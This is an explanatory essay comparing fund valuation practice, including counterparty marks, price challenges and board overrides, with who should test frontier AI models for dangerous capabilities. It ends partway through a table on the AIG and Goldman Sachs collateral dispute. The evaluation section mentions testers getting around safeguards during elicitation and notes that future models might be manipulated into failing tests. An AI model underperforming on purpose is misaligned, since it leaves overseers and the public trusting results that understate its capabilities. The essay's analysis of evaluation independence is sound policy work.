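# Counterparty marks, independent pricing and who should test frontier AI models for dangerous capabilities

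## How funds are valued and how AI models are tested for dangerous capabilities

An investment fund pools money from many investors to buy assets such as shares, bonds, loans or privately negotiated contracts. Fund valuation means deciding what those assets are worth on a given date. Valuing a share that trades all day on an exchange takes seconds. But if nobody has bought or sold a loan since the fund made it, someone has to estimate its value, and the people who know the loan best are often people whose pay depends on that estimate.

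A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could seriously help someone carry out acts that cause severe harm, such as launching a large cyberattack or making a biological weapon, or could carry out such acts itself. Developers, the companies that train the most advanced ("frontier") models, run these tests on their own models and sometimes let outside bodies run them too. The results bear on which safeguards a model needs and whether the developer should release it.

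Writers on AI policy often compare testing for dangerous capabilities with financial audit. Fund valuation is a less familiar but useful comparison, because the fund industry has had to work out when it can accept a figure from an interested party and when it needs one from someone else.

### Net asset value

A fund's net asset value (NAV) is its assets minus its liabilities. In an example from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's investor guide, *Net Asset Value (NAV)*, a fund with $100 million of assets and $10 million of liabilities has a NAV of $90 million. Dividing the NAV by the number of shares gives the NAV per share. Investors in an ordinary mutual fund buy and sell at that price, plus or minus fees, and the fund recalculates it at least once every business day. Hedge funds and similar "alternative" funds hold more assets that are hard to value. They typically formally value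 their holdings at least once a month, according to the *Guide to Sound Practices for the Valuation of Investments* (2018) from the Alternative Investment Management Association (AIMA), a trade body.

Investors enter or leave such a fund by dealing with the fund itself at a calculated price, so an error in that price moves money from some investors to others. Suppose the fund with 10 million shares overstates one holding and reports a NAV of $110 million when the true figure is $100 million. An investor who leaves with 1 million shares receives $11 million for a stake worth $10 million. The other 9 million shares now have $89 million behind them, or about $9.89 each instead of $10. The remaining investors may never find out about this loss, which occurred through no fault of the investor who left. If the fund had understated the holding, the investor who left would have borne the loss.

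The manager, meaning the firm that chooses the fund's investments, has a more direct interest in the fund's NAV. According to AIMA, managers usually charge a management fee based on NAV and, in most cases, a performance fee that is a percentage of any growth in NAV. That growth can include large gains on assets the fund has not yet sold. A manager that charges 2% of NAV a year and 20% of gains would collect an extra $200,000 a year in management fees from a $10 million overstatement, plus $2 million in performance fees if the whole overstatement counts as a gain.

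Managers sometimes want a low figure, though. A consultation paper from the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global association of securities regulators, covered incentives both to overvalue and to undervalue assets (*Valuing Collective Investment Schemes (CIS)*, 2025). A manager may undervalue an asset to avoid a reputation for overvaluing, or to make the fund's returns look smoother than they are. IOSCO cited a review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which found some managers making cautious adjustments that left more room for a gain on the eventual sale.

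### Who takes part in a valuation

A fund might hold an option it bought privately from a bank. The fund's manager picked the option and will decide when to exit it. The bank is the counterparty, the other party to the contract. It values the same option for its own books, so it can easily supply a mark, which is the value someone assigns to a position on a given date.

The fund administrator keeps the fund's books. At month-end it obtains a mark for every position, adds up the portfolio, and subtracts fees and other liabilities to get the NAV. It gets many of its prices from pricing vendors, which collect and sell market data. For holdings that call for judgment, the fund may also hire an independent valuation expert. AIMA's guide describes several things the expert might provide, which differ a good deal in strength. The expert can say that the manager's figure is "not unreasonable", go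 further and call it reasonable, or estimate a range from which the manager or the fund's board picks a number.

Once a year, the auditor examines the fund's financial statements, reviews how the fund arrived at its valuations and usually tests some of the year-end marks. AIMA warns investors not to treat the audit opinion as full verification of every NAV during the year. The fund's board, or the equivalent governing body if the fund is not a company, oversees all these firms. It approves the valuation policy, which sets out in advance which price sources the fund uses and how to settle disagreements. The board can delegate most of the work, but it keeps ultimate responsibility for the result.

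The roles can overlap. If the fund is a partnership, its governing body is typically the general partner, which is usually the manager or its affiliate. Some managers also calculate the NAV themselves. AIMA considered this unusual by 2018, although it persisted in some real estate and private equity funds.

Even a fully separate administrator may know very little about a hard-to-value position. For these positions, AIMA expects the manager to have a large say in the valuation and sometimes to be the main source of the mark. It also tells funds not to assume that an outside provider has accepted the risk of a wrong valuation unless the provider has specifically agreed to. An administrator can do its arithmetic correctly and still publish a wrong NAV if somebody gives it a wrong mark.

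### Fair value and its three levels

A mark is usually judged against fair value. *IFRS 13 Fair Value Measurement* (2011), the international accounting standard issued by the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), defines fair value as the price at which the holder could sell an asset in an orderly transaction between market participants on the measurement date. Accountants call this an exit price. It can differ from what the fund paid and from what the manager thinks the asset will eventually be worth. "Orderly" excludes a fire sale. The holder's own plans are irrelevant under the standard, so a manager who intends to keep a loan until the borrower repays it in full must still estimate what a buyer would pay for it today.

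Often there is no such buyer to ask, so accountants sort valuations by the evidence behind them. The trade association MFA, in *Investment manager valuation of illiquid assets*, offers simple examples of the three levels:

- **Level 1:** the asset has a quoted price in an active market. A share listed on a stock exchange is the standard case, and the fund uses the closing price.
- **Level 2:** the exact asset has no reliable price, but similar assets do. A fund might value Company A's bond from recent trades in a comparable bond issued by Company B.
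- **Level 3:** the valuation depends on significant inputs that nobody can observe in a market. A private loan with unusual terms belongs here.

According to IAS Plus's *IFRS 13 — Fair Value Measurement*, a valuation that mixes inputs from different levels takes the level of the lowest-level input that is significant to the whole measurement. A model that uses a dozen market prices and one guess therefore produces a Level 3 valuation if the guess significantly affects the result.

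A private loan shows how much one guess can matter. A common method is discounted cash flow, which adds up the payments that the fund expects to receive and reduces each one according to how far off and how risky it is:

value = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + … + Cₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ

Each C is one year's payment, and r is the return a buyer would demand. Suppose a borrower owes $100 million in three years and pays $8 million of interest every year until then. The loan is worth about $95.0 million if buyers would demand 10%, and about $90.4 million if they would demand 12%. No exchange publishes the right rate for this borrower, and someone who chooses 10% over 12% adds more than $4 million to the fund's assets.

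MFA, which represents managers, makes the fair point that two managers can value the same asset differently without either being inaccurate or biased. But if honest estimates run from $90 million to $95 million, a manager who always picks the top of the range is hard to tell apart from one who believes the top figure is right.

This problem now affects more people. IOSCO published its final recommendations on fund valuation on June 1, 2026. In *IOSCO publishes Final report on Valuing Collective Investment Schemes (CIS)* (2026), Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF, linked the update to growth in funds that hold private and other hard-to-value assets, and to the growing number of ordinary savers who invest in them. The law firm Simmons & Simmons reproduced all thirteen recommendations in *IOSCO publishes recommendations on the valuation of CIS* (2026). They include valuing every asset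 at fair value and keeping "an appropriate level of independence" in the valuation process.

### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

Testers of AI models also have to estimate something they cannot look up. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute wrote after about a year of testing models, is a good early account of the method. Models have changed greatly since then, but the sequence of steps it describes is still a helpful guide.

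Testers first work out who might cause harm and what obstacles that person faces today, a step the institute calls risk modelling. A cyber evaluation might consider an attacker who wants to break into well-defended computer systems. A biology evaluation might consider someone with little laboratory training who wants to produce a known pathogen. These choices shape the rest of the test. If the attacker is a beginner, for instance, the prompts should be ones a beginner would write.

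Next, testers choose tasks that stand in for the threat. A common cyber format is "capture the flag", in which the model must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. The institute found that a model's performance can vary greatly from one area of cybersecurity to another, so testers need a wide range of these tasks.

Biological capabilities are harder to test, since nobody can safely ask a model to help make a real weapon and see what happens, so testers use proxies. One kind is a fixed set of questions, which *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from the Georgetown University research center CSET, likens to a student's exam. Another kind measures what people can do with the model's help. In the GPT-4 era, Los Alamos National Laboratory planned a study with OpenAI in which experts would carry out and troubleshoot a harmless laboratory protocol. An "uplift trial" also compares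 people who have the model with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. Anthropic evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, using automated tests, probing by experts and two uplift trials, one on a virology protocol.

A model's first answer is often far from its best. Elicitation means getting the model to show the most it can do. Testers rewrite prompts, give the model software tools, train it further on similar tasks and get around safeguards that would make it refuse. This takes skill, time and computing power, and the AI Security Institute admitted that it was a long way from claiming to get as much out of a model as a motivated attacker could.

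As a result, a pass is stronger evidence than a fail. A model that completes a hard task without having seen the answer can do that task, but when a model fails, it may lack the ability or the testers may not have tried hard enough. The institute also said that future systems might be manipulated into failing particular tests. Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability if testers tune the model on the tasks they later use to score it, so the institute keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

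**Scoring and baselines.** Some tasks, such as capture-the-flag exercises, are easy to score because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. For open-ended biology answers, experts need to write a marking guide. Another AI model can then grade the answers, once testers have checked its marks against those of human experts. Testers also need to compare the raw score with a baseline, which might be the scores of specialists, beginners or earlier models, depending on the threat.

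Time limits how much testing anyone can do. The institute's automated tests took a few days, while full expert probing and uplift trials could take several weeks. It planned to run the quick tests first and go deeper if they turned up something worrying. This saves effort, but it works only if the quick tests rarely miss a danger that the slow ones would catch, and the institute regarded that as an open scientific question.

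A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

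A test score alone can't settle whether a model has a dangerous capability. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not "rule out" critical cyber capabilities. It had rated its earlier models no higher than "High", the level below. By September 3, the company had concluded that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold (*Safety overview*, 2026).

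Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5 model had reached the company's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which covers known weapons, but not its second, which covers novel ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". By then, Anthropic had moved away from treating thresholds as yes-or-no tests. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview test results, dates the change to February 2026, when a new version of the company's safety policy put more weight on overall assessments of risk.

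A developer can still release a model that crosses a threshold. OpenAI released Astra with extra restrictions on the day it published the safety overview. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), these included stricter isolation of the model, encryption of its saved copies and more monitoring. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is a version of Mythos 5 with more safeguards. When its filters detect cybersecurity work, a less capable model takes over. Measures like these cost money and can turn away legitimate customers, so a developer loses money when it finds a dangerous capability, much as a fund manager loses part of a fee when marking down a loan.

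### Relying on a figure without being able to check it

Most fund investors never see how a fund's net asset value (NAV) is calculated. They may know that the fund owns private loans, but they lack the borrowers' accounts and the discount rates needed to revalue those loans. They still have to buy or sell at the published price.

People who rely on AI evaluations have even less information than investors, who at least chose their fund. They include governments, businesses whose systems a model might attack, and members of the public who may never use the model. They usually get a report written by the developer, and such reports can be hard to compare. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined three reports from different developers. All three included some version of the same virology test but gave different sets of details about it. Publishing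 everything would carry its own risk, because a detailed account of a biological threat can be dangerous.

One response is to bring in somebody from outside. Outside evaluators already test some frontier models, but mostly because developers choose to let them in, as Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). An outsider also starts out knowing less. IOSCO acknowledges that a fund's own portfolio staff may be the most reliable source of information about a complex asset, or the only one. A developer likewise knows how it trained its model and has had longer than anyone else to learn how to get good work out of it. Excluding these insiders would lose what they know, but they may gain from a wrong valuation or test result.

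## How administrators price a position that rarely trades

Fund administrators rarely exclude insiders. They collect figures from several parties, rank those parties in advance, and ask anyone who wants to depart from the ranking to justify it. AIMA, which describes this procedure in detail in its 2018 guide, sees the main difficulty with complex assets as a tension between independence and expertise. Most steps in the procedure are meant to get some of both.

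A made-up fund can show how the steps fit together. It has $190 million of other net assets and one swap, a private contract in which the fund and a bank exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate or a share index. At month-end, three parties put a value on the swap:

| Who supplies the mark | Value of the swap | Difference from the vendor | Resulting NAV |
|---|---|---|---|
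| Manager | $12.0m | +27.7% | $202.0m |
| Independent vendor | $9.4m | none | $199.4m |
| Counterparty (the bank) | $9.0m | −4.3% | $199.0m |

The administrator has to publish a single NAV. Suppose the fund's valuation policy names the vendor as the primary source and the counterparty as the secondary, and allows the counterparty's price to differ from the vendor's by up to 5%.

### The valuation policy and its ranked list of sources

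AIMA recommends that a fund's board approve a written valuation policy before launch, review it at least once a year, and ideally update it before the fund trades a new type of asset. The manager or the administrator often writes the first draft. The administrator has to carry out the policy, so it should see the draft at least four weeks before launch.

The core of the policy is a table called a price matrix. For each type of asset, it lists a primary source, at least one secondary source, a cut-off time for the price, and the largest difference the fund will tolerate. It also specifies which point to use in the spread between the bid, the price at which a dealer will buy the asset, and the ask, the higher price at which the dealer will sell it. Hard-to-value assets may need three or more sources, ranked by preference. The rest of the policy covers who does what, when a price counts as stale,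 how the fund approves a valuation model, and what happens when the sources disagree.

The ranking is largely meant to prevent cherry-picking. If the fund chose its source each month after seeing all the figures, the manager could argue for its own model in March and the bank's mark in April, depending on which was higher. Setting the order in advance removes most of that freedom, but some has to remain because a method that worked last year may stop producing a fair value. IOSCO's consultation draft allowed funds to change methods for this reason, but proposed that senior management should know about each change and approve the more important ones.

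A very strict policy can also backfire. AIMA gives the example of distressed debt, which is owed by borrowers in serious financial trouble. A policy might require the administrator to get two broker quotes without the manager's help. But if the brokers only cooperate when the manager encourages them to, virtually every such position will breach the policy and go to the board. AIMA prefers a robust policy that allows for the manager's help to a stricter one that nobody can follow.

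### The primary price and the secondary check

For a listed share, the administrator checks the closing price on one data feed against a second feed. A swap has no comparable market price, so its price has to come from a model, the counterparty or a specialist pricing service. AIMA recommends using more than one of these where possible.

In the example, the administrator gets the $9.4 million figure from the vendor and compares it with the bank's $9.0 million. AIMA says the administrator should control this comparison, without unsolicited interference from the manager. The manager can still look at the finished NAV before investors see it, but has to raise any objection through a formal channel such as the board.

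By 2018, AIMA considered it poor practice to accept an independent vendor's price without checking it. Whoever is in charge of the valuation should understand which model and inputs the vendor used, and should corroborate the price at every valuation date. It also helps to confirm that the primary and secondary prices come from different providers, because two prices from the same provider will agree even when they are wrong.

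Administrators also check how prices change over time. One report lists every position whose price has not changed since last month, which would be suspicious for a swap linked to a share index that had moved. Another lists unusually large changes. Funds can also backtest old marks by comparing them with later sale prices, but only after a sale.

### Why the counterparty's mark usually comes second

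AIMA expects funds to use a counterparty bank's mark mostly as a secondary price or as a check on a model, even though the mark is usually easy to get and the bank knows the contract well.

One reason is that the counterparty is not independent of the transaction. The swap's value to the fund is roughly what the bank stands to pay. A low mark could help the bank if the fund asks to close the contract early, or if the two sides post collateral according to its value. IOSCO also raised this conflict in its draft, and pointed out that the bank or an affiliate may hold a position in the same direction as the fund's or the opposite one. An administrator therefore can't assume that a counterparty's mark is always too low and add a few percent to correct it.

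AIMA's other reasons for caution would apply even if every bank were perfectly honest:

- The bank may use a different pricing point from the fund, for instance a different time of day.
- Two banks may give different values for identical trades.
- The figure on the bank's statement comes from its back office, and may not match the levels at which its traders would deal.
- New trades can take a while to appear on statements.
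- The fund often can't see which inputs the bank observed and which it estimated, so it may rely on the mark more heavily than the bank does.

The last of these seems especially important for an asset that rarely trades. A bank may produce a rough estimate to keep its own records up to date, and a fund may then treat it as a market price. The bank hasn't misled anyone, but the fund has given the number more authority than the bank did.

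An administrator can fix some of these problems. If the bank valued the swap several hours before the fund's cut-off time, the administrator can adjust the mark for how far the underlying index has moved since. It can also use one counterparty's price for all identical trades. Neither adjustment addresses the conflict of interest. To deal with that, IOSCO's draft suggested looking at the price provider's reputation and track record, comparing its price with a third party's or with the prices of related instruments, and working backwards from the price to the assumptions behind it. For instance, if the swap's value depends on how much a share index will fluctuate, the administrator can calculate the fluctuation implied by the bank's $9.0 million price and compare it with the level implied by exchange-traded options.

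A counterparty's mark can still be good evidence. When a manager prices part of a portfolio, AIMA wants the administrator to compare the manager's price with both the administrator's own independent valuation and a counterparty mark. In the example, the manager gains from a high figure and the bank probably gains from a low one. The bank's mark would be a poor final valuation, but it is useful for catching an overstatement by the manager. It is $3.0 million below the manager's figure and only $0.4 million below the vendor's. The manager's mark is therefore probably too high, although the vendor and the bank may be using the same standard model and missing the same unusual term in the contract.

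### When a broker's quote is reliable

Administrators can also ask dealers what they would pay for an asset. These dealers need not be parties to the fund's own contract, which removes one conflict of interest. This works better for thinly traded bonds than for swaps, since the fund can sell a bond to any dealer who wants it.

AIMA has five tests for how much weight such a quote deserves: whether the dealer has any relationship with the fund that would let the manager control or influence it, whether the dealer makes a market in the same type of instrument, and whether the quote reflects conditions on the valuation date, is binding, and comes with restrictions or disclaimers. A binding, up-to-date quote from an unaffiliated dealer who trades this kind of bond every week is strong evidence of fair value. An indicative quote, which the dealer doesn't have to honor, is weaker evidence.

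Few quotes for illiquid assets are likely to pass all five tests. AIMA concedes that a fund cannot always get a quote at which it could realistically trade, and that dealers may base their quotes on few or no real transactions. A fund with only poor quotes needs to find another source or estimate the price itself with a model.

AIMA wants dealers to send their quotes directly to the administrator, because a manager who forwards quotes can leave some out. Dealers don't always cooperate, since the administrator may have little leverage over them. One workaround is for the dealer to copy the administrator into its emails with the manager. The fund should normally use the same dealers every month and require an explanation and approval before replacing one.

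Finally, the policy should specify in advance how to combine quotes. Suppose three dealers quote 88, 90 and 97 cents on the dollar for a bond. The median is 90, the average is about 91.7, and the average after discarding the lowest quote as an outlier is 93.5. All three methods sound reasonable, so a manager who can choose between them after seeing the quotes can change the price by up to 3.5 cents.

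### Tolerances

A tolerance is the largest difference between two prices that the fund will accept without investigating further. In the example, the tolerance is 5% of the vendor's price, or $0.47 million, so the counterparty's mark falls within the accepted range of $8.93 million to $9.87 million but the manager's does not.

AIMA says funds can also set tolerances as an amount of money, a share of NAV, a measure of risk, or some combination. The choice can matter a lot. If this fund tolerated differences of up to 0.5% of NAV, the limit would be about $1.0 million, and the manager could mark the swap at almost $10.4 million before anyone had to question it.

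In some funds, the administrator gathers its own prices and compares them with the manager's. AIMA says the policy should specify which price goes into the NAV when the two fall within the tolerance. If the policy picks the manager's price, the manager can effectively choose any price within the tolerance. It could mark this swap at $9.87 million every month, $0.47 million above the vendor's price, without triggering an alarm.

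Small differences like this can add up. If a fund held $100 million of hard-to-value assets and its manager marked each one 4.9% too high, no single position would breach a 5% tolerance, but the NAV would be $4.9 million too high. Some policies therefore also limit the total difference across the portfolio.

Averaging the marks would be a mistake here. The Standards Board for Alternative Investments (SBAI) publishes voluntary standards for investment managers. According to its *Feedback on CP5.1/2025 Private Market Valuations and Amendments in Tracked Changes* (2026), a manager whose valuation methods give widely divergent results should find out why they differ and choose the most reliable one, rather than simply average or weight them. That guidance concerns different methods, but the case for applying it to marks from different parties is even stronger, because a party that knows its figure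 will go into an average has a reason to exaggerate. The average of the three marks for the swap is about $10.1 million, and every extra $3 million that the manager adds to its own mark raises the average by $1 million.

### The price challenge

A price challenge is a request to a vendor to confirm that its price is accurate. A challenge usually follows when the primary price differs from a secondary source or other market data by more than the tolerance. Here, the vendor's price is close to the counterparty's, so the administrator has no reason of its own to challenge it. The manager does, because it thinks the vendor's price is $2.6 million too low.

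AIMA wants the policy to state who is responsible for challenging a price. The contract with the vendor should cover how a challenge works, how long an answer should take, how much supporting detail the vendor will give and whom to contact if the matter drags on. If the administrator passes on the manager's objection and evidence, the vendor can change its price, confirm it, or conclude that it cannot price the swap on that date.

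A manager who challenges a vendor's price may well be right. For example, the vendor's model may leave out a minimum payment that the contract guarantees the fund. The vendor would then raise its price, and the valuation would be more accurate because of the challenge. But managers can also use challenges to pressure a vendor. AIMA suggests that before hiring a vendor, funds ask how quickly and how often it revises its prices after a manager presents broker quotes or records of trades. A vendor that nearly always revises its prices provides little check on the manager, though one that never does may be ignoring good evidence.

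If the vendor confirms its price, it should explain why in enough detail to satisfy the administrator. The fund can then use that price and record the reasons for any gap with the secondary sources, or override the price if its policy allows.

### Overrides and the fund board

IOSCO's draft defined a price override as rejecting a value determined under the fund's established policy. In the example, this would mean setting aside the vendor's $9.4 million and using another figure.

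A dispute like this goes to the fund's board, which hears from each side and decides on the fairest price. The board can ask an independent expert for help. AIMA puts the burden of proof on the manager, who has to show that $12.0 million is right, or at least better than the vendor's figure. AIMA's model policy has blanks for the number of directors who must take part, the deadline for each side's arguments and the time allowed for a decision. The board should approve any departure from the policy before the administrator releases the NAV, and some administrators won't depart from it without a written board resolution.

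If the board accepts the manager's mark, the NAV rises by $2.6 million, or about 1.3%, from $199.4 million to $202.0 million. A 20% performance fee rises by $0.52 million if the whole difference counts as a gain. An investor who redeems a tenth of the fund receives $20.20 million instead of $19.94 million before fees. If the vendor's price was right, the remaining investors have overpaid the departing investor by $0.26 million.

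The board can't play it safe by always choosing the lower figure, though. If the manager was right, using $9.4 million costs the departing investor the same $0.26 million. AIMA makes this point about prudence in general. A fund whose investors enter and leave at a single price can't apply caution automatically, even though caution is a respectable habit in accounting.

On the evidence so far, a careful board would probably use $9.4 million. Two sources with different interests agree to within 5%, and the manager, who disagrees, stands to earn a larger fee. The board could reasonably change its mind if the manager pointed to a specific contract term that the other two had missed, but it should not do so just because the manager claims to understand the swap better.

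IOSCO's draft added that the fund should identify who may override a price, record the reason at the time, and review the valuation method if the same asset's price is overridden repeatedly. The review seems sensible because each override might look justified when the board considers it separately. If the manager wins an override on the same swap six months in a row, either the vendor's method doesn't suit the swap or the board is too easy to persuade.

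The procedure is only as independent as the board. In a partnership run by the manager or its affiliate, a dispute with the manager would go back to the manager. To address this, AIMA recommends a valuation committee with a written charter. Where possible, most of its members should not report to the people making the investment decisions, and preferably their pay should not depend directly on the fund's performance. They also need to be senior enough to stand up to the investment team. AIMA would prefer some members from outside the firm, but admits that competent people who are available at every valuation may be hard to find. A committee of the manager's own staff is better than nothing, but its members still work for a firm that earns more when the NAV is higher.

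### When the manager has the best information

Sometimes the manager is the best available source for a price. AIMA accepts this most readily for Level 3 assets such as complex derivatives, structured products, stakes in private companies and bonds that rarely trade. It gives the example of a fund that holds a private company's convertible debt, which the fund can exchange for shares. The manager may have a better idea of the company's future cash flows than anyone else involved in the valuation.

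The board can then agree in advance that the manager will be the primary source. This differs from an override because the manager is not asking for an exception to the policy. But the manager should give the administrator enough evidence to support its figure, and what counts as evidence depends on the asset:

- **Thinly traded bonds and shares:** broker quotes or a report on recent trading.
- **Privately negotiated derivatives:** the details of the manager's own model-based calculation.
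- **Loans to private companies and stakes in them:** comparisons with similar companies, reports on recent deals, a discounted cash flow model, or a weighted combination of these.

If the fund regularly invests in private assets, the board or the manager's valuation committee might discuss each asset at a monthly meeting and send the minutes to the administrator. If the administrator finds the evidence inadequate and can't confirm the figure another way, it should raise the matter with the board. The board should also check from time to time that the fund still needs the manager's input and that the manager's assumptions are still reasonable.

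Good records let an administrator repeat the calculation and notice if the discount rate has fallen since last month, but they can't show that the original rate was correct, because many of the inputs are subjective. That may be why AIMA still prefers that the manager never be the only source of a price. Where the manager is the only source, AIMA considers it useful for the financial statements to disclose the percentage of NAV involved.

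### When to hire an independent valuation expert

For assets that no pricing service covers well, the alternative to relying on the manager is to pay an expert. AIMA says an expert should examine a sample of the Level 3 assets if they make up a high proportion of the portfolio, and should specifically value any single Level 3 asset that is significant in size. If the manager values an investment above a size that the fund has set in advance, an expert should value it, or confirm that the manager's figure is reasonable, at least once every 12 months. AIMA also wants boards to push for an expert whenever the manager calculates the fund's NAV itself.

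AIMA doesn't put numbers on "high proportion" or "significant", so each fund has to choose its own. Suppose the policy requires an expert for any position above 5% of NAV, and the swap is 4.7% of NAV at the vendor's price and 5.9% at the manager's. The parties would have to settle part of the dispute before they knew whether they needed an expert. A fund could avoid this by applying the limit to the highest mark anyone has proposed.

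Expert reports can also be too infrequent. AIMA says experts should ideally report as often as investors can redeem, but its minimum for large positions is once a year. If a fund deals monthly and has only an annual check, investors trade at a price based on the manager's figure on eleven of the year's twelve dealing days.

Hiring an expert does not oblige the manager to use the expert's valuation. Under SBAI's 2026 standards, managers should tell investors whether they have any legal or contractual duty to adopt an outside valuation. They should also disclose when they have altered or ignored one, and keep a record of their reasons. The standards don't make the outside valuation binding, but these disclosures would let investors see how often the manager disagrees with the expert it hired.

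### What is sound practice and what is law

Most of the procedure described so far is sound practice, but no law requires it in this form. AIMA tells readers to follow the law wherever it conflicts with AIMA's guide. SBAI's standards apply only to managers who have signed up to them, and those managers have at least a year from April 2026 to adopt the new standards.

IOSCO has more authority because its members are the regulators, but its recommendations are not law either. It expects national regulators to promote them, and each country can adapt them. None of the thirteen final recommendations that Simmons & Simmons reproduced requires a fund to use an outside vendor. The seventh says that funds should investigate any outside valuer before appointing it and at intervals afterwards. The consultation draft had said only that funds with illiquid assets "may consider" appointing one.

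The final version is also softer than the draft on a point directly relevant to the swap. The draft's fourth recommendation called for an independent party to review price overrides, while the final version recommends "appropriate and proportionate oversight". The change may be smaller than it looks, because a footnote in the draft already said that the fund's own board or valuation committee might count as an independent party.

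Law firms disagree about which funds IOSCO's final recommendations cover. Simmons & Simmons and Hogan Lovells' *IOSCO Publishes Its Final Report on the Valuation of Collective Investment Schemes* agree that they apply to authorized open-ended funds other than money market funds. Simmons & Simmons also describes them as potential good practice for other funds, such as private hedge funds, but Hogan Lovells reports that IOSCO specifically did not intend this. The draft supported Simmons & Simmons' reading, but IOSCO may have changed its position after the consultation.

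In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 2a-5 in December 2020. The rule binds registered funds, such as mutual funds, but not private hedge funds. When an investment has no readily available market quotation, the fund must determine its fair value in good faith. IOSCO explains that a quotation counts as readily available only if it is a reliable, unadjusted price for an identical investment in an active market. The swap has no such price. The fund must choose an appropriate valuation method and apply it consistently, but can switch to one that represents fair value equally well or better.

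The rule lets the board assign this work to the fund's investment adviser, meaning its manager. But the adviser must keep the work reasonably separate from portfolio management, so that the people who picked the swap can't decide its value or exert substantial influence over it. The fund doesn't have to use pricing services, but if it does, it must evaluate them and have a process for challenging their prices. A separate SEC rule, 38a-1, requires the board, including a majority of its independent directors, to approve the fund's compliance policies. American law therefore requires some of the people overseeing a valuation to be independent, but they can be directors with no experience of valuing swaps.

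In the European Union, Article 19 of the 2011 Alternative Investment Fund Managers Directive (AIFMD) gives managers of hedge funds, private equity funds and similar vehicles two options. The manager can appoint an external valuer who is independent of both the fund and the manager. Or it can value the assets itself, provided that the valuation work is functionally independent of portfolio management and that pay policy and other measures limit conflicts of interest. AIMA stresses that the manager remains responsible and liable for the valuation even if it hires outsiders to do some of the work.

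Article 19 also comes closer than the American rule to requiring an outside check. If a manager values its own funds, the national regulator may require it to have its procedures or valuations verified by an external valuer or, where appropriate, an auditor. If the regulator doesn't require this, the manager can keep the whole process in-house.

Both legal systems therefore require the people who value an asset to be separate from the people who chose it, but they don't routinely require an independent firm. A manager like the one in the example could lawfully value the swap without a vendor, as long as a properly separated team did the work and could defend its method. That team would not necessarily arrive at $12.0 million.

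The strongest call for an outside opinion on price comes from a voluntary standard and covers a narrow set of deals. Under SBAI's 2026 standards, a manager that moves a private asset from one of its own funds to another, or sells one to a related party, should commission an independent valuation or an opinion on the fairness of the price before the deal closes. A buyer normally has reason to resist a price that is too high, but when the same manager acts for both sides, nobody in the negotiation has a clear reason to object.

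## Which party in a fund the AI developer resembles

To borrow any of these rules for AI, someone first has to decide who plays which part. The table gives a rough match.

| In a fund | In testing an AI model | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | The developer | Well: it knows the most and gains from a favorable result |
| Counterparty | Perhaps an insurer, a large customer or a rival developer | Poorly: few of them have money riding on the result |
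| Independent vendor or valuation expert | Private evaluators and government institutes | Fairly well, though they depend on the developer for access |
| Administrator | Nobody; the developer does most of this work itself | No match |
| Fund board | The developer's board | Poorly: it answers for the developer |
| Investors | Governments, businesses and the public | Partly: they rely on the result, but many never chose to take part |

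### Why the developer is more like a manager than a counterparty

Like a fund manager, an AI developer knows what it is judging better than anyone else, supplies most of the evidence about it and usually earns more if the result is favorable.

A counterparty also knows the position well and has a stake in its value, but its interest can be opposed to the manager's, which is why the bank's mark on the swap was a useful check on the manager's mark. A developer's test of its own model doesn't provide that kind of check, because the developer would be checking itself.

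A developer that sells access to its model is a counterparty to each customer, and customers should treat its safety claims as a seller's claims. But most of the people a dangerous model could hurt are not customers and have no contract with the developer. Their position is closer to that of a fund's investors.

The match with the manager is imperfect too, because two differences make the developer's figure less trustworthy than a manager's. The developer owes much less to a stranger whose hospital might suffer a cyberattack than managers, who generally have legal duties to their investors, owe to those investors. It is also judging its own product, rather than valuing assets that other people created. But the developer has some reason to want an accurate answer, since it could lose its reputation and face lawsuits if its model causes a disaster.

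The developer also does work that a fund would give to others. It chooses the tests, runs most of them, decides how to combine the results and publishes the conclusion. In fund terms, it acts as both manager and administrator, and it writes the valuation policy. By 2018, AIMA thought it unusual for a manager to calculate its own fund's NAV, but AI developers normally do the equivalent.

### What Goldman Sachs' marks revealed about AIG

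If the developer resembles the fund manager, AI testing has no obvious counterparty. A dispute from the financial crisis helps show what testing lacks without one.

American International Group (AIG), a large insurer, had sold credit default swaps to banks. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller covers the loss if a bond defaults. AIG's swaps covered the safest slices of bundles of mortgage bonds, and Goldman Sachs had bought protection on about $23 billion of them. AIG had to hand over cash as collateral if the market value of the securities it had insured fell far enough. Hardly anyone was trading these securities, so the two companies argued about their value for more than a year.

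The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, assembled the documents for a 2010 hearing. Its *AIG/Goldman Sachs Collateral Call Timeline* (2010) includes an AIG email about a smaller contract with the French bank Société Générale. The sums in it fit a simple formula, with marks as a percentage of face value:

collateral = amount insured × (100 − mark − threshold) / 100

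The contract covered $422 million and had a threshold of 8 points. At Société Générale's mark of 82.5, which came from Goldman, AIG owed 9.5% of $422 million, or about $40 million. At AIG's own mark of 96.5, it owed nothing. According to the same email, AIG hoped to get JPMorgan to raise its mark on another contract from about 91 to above 92, which would eliminate the demand for cash. JPMorgan decided that its model was inaccurate and asked one of its traders, who priced the contract at 75.

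The main dispute involved much larger sums:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 27, 2007 | Goldman demands $1.81 billion |
| August 2, 2007 | Goldman cuts its demand to $1.2 billion after switching from bid prices to the midpoint between bid and ask |
| August 10, 2007 | AIG posts $450 million without accepting Goldman's marks |
| November 2, 2007 | Goldman asks for a further $2.8 billion |
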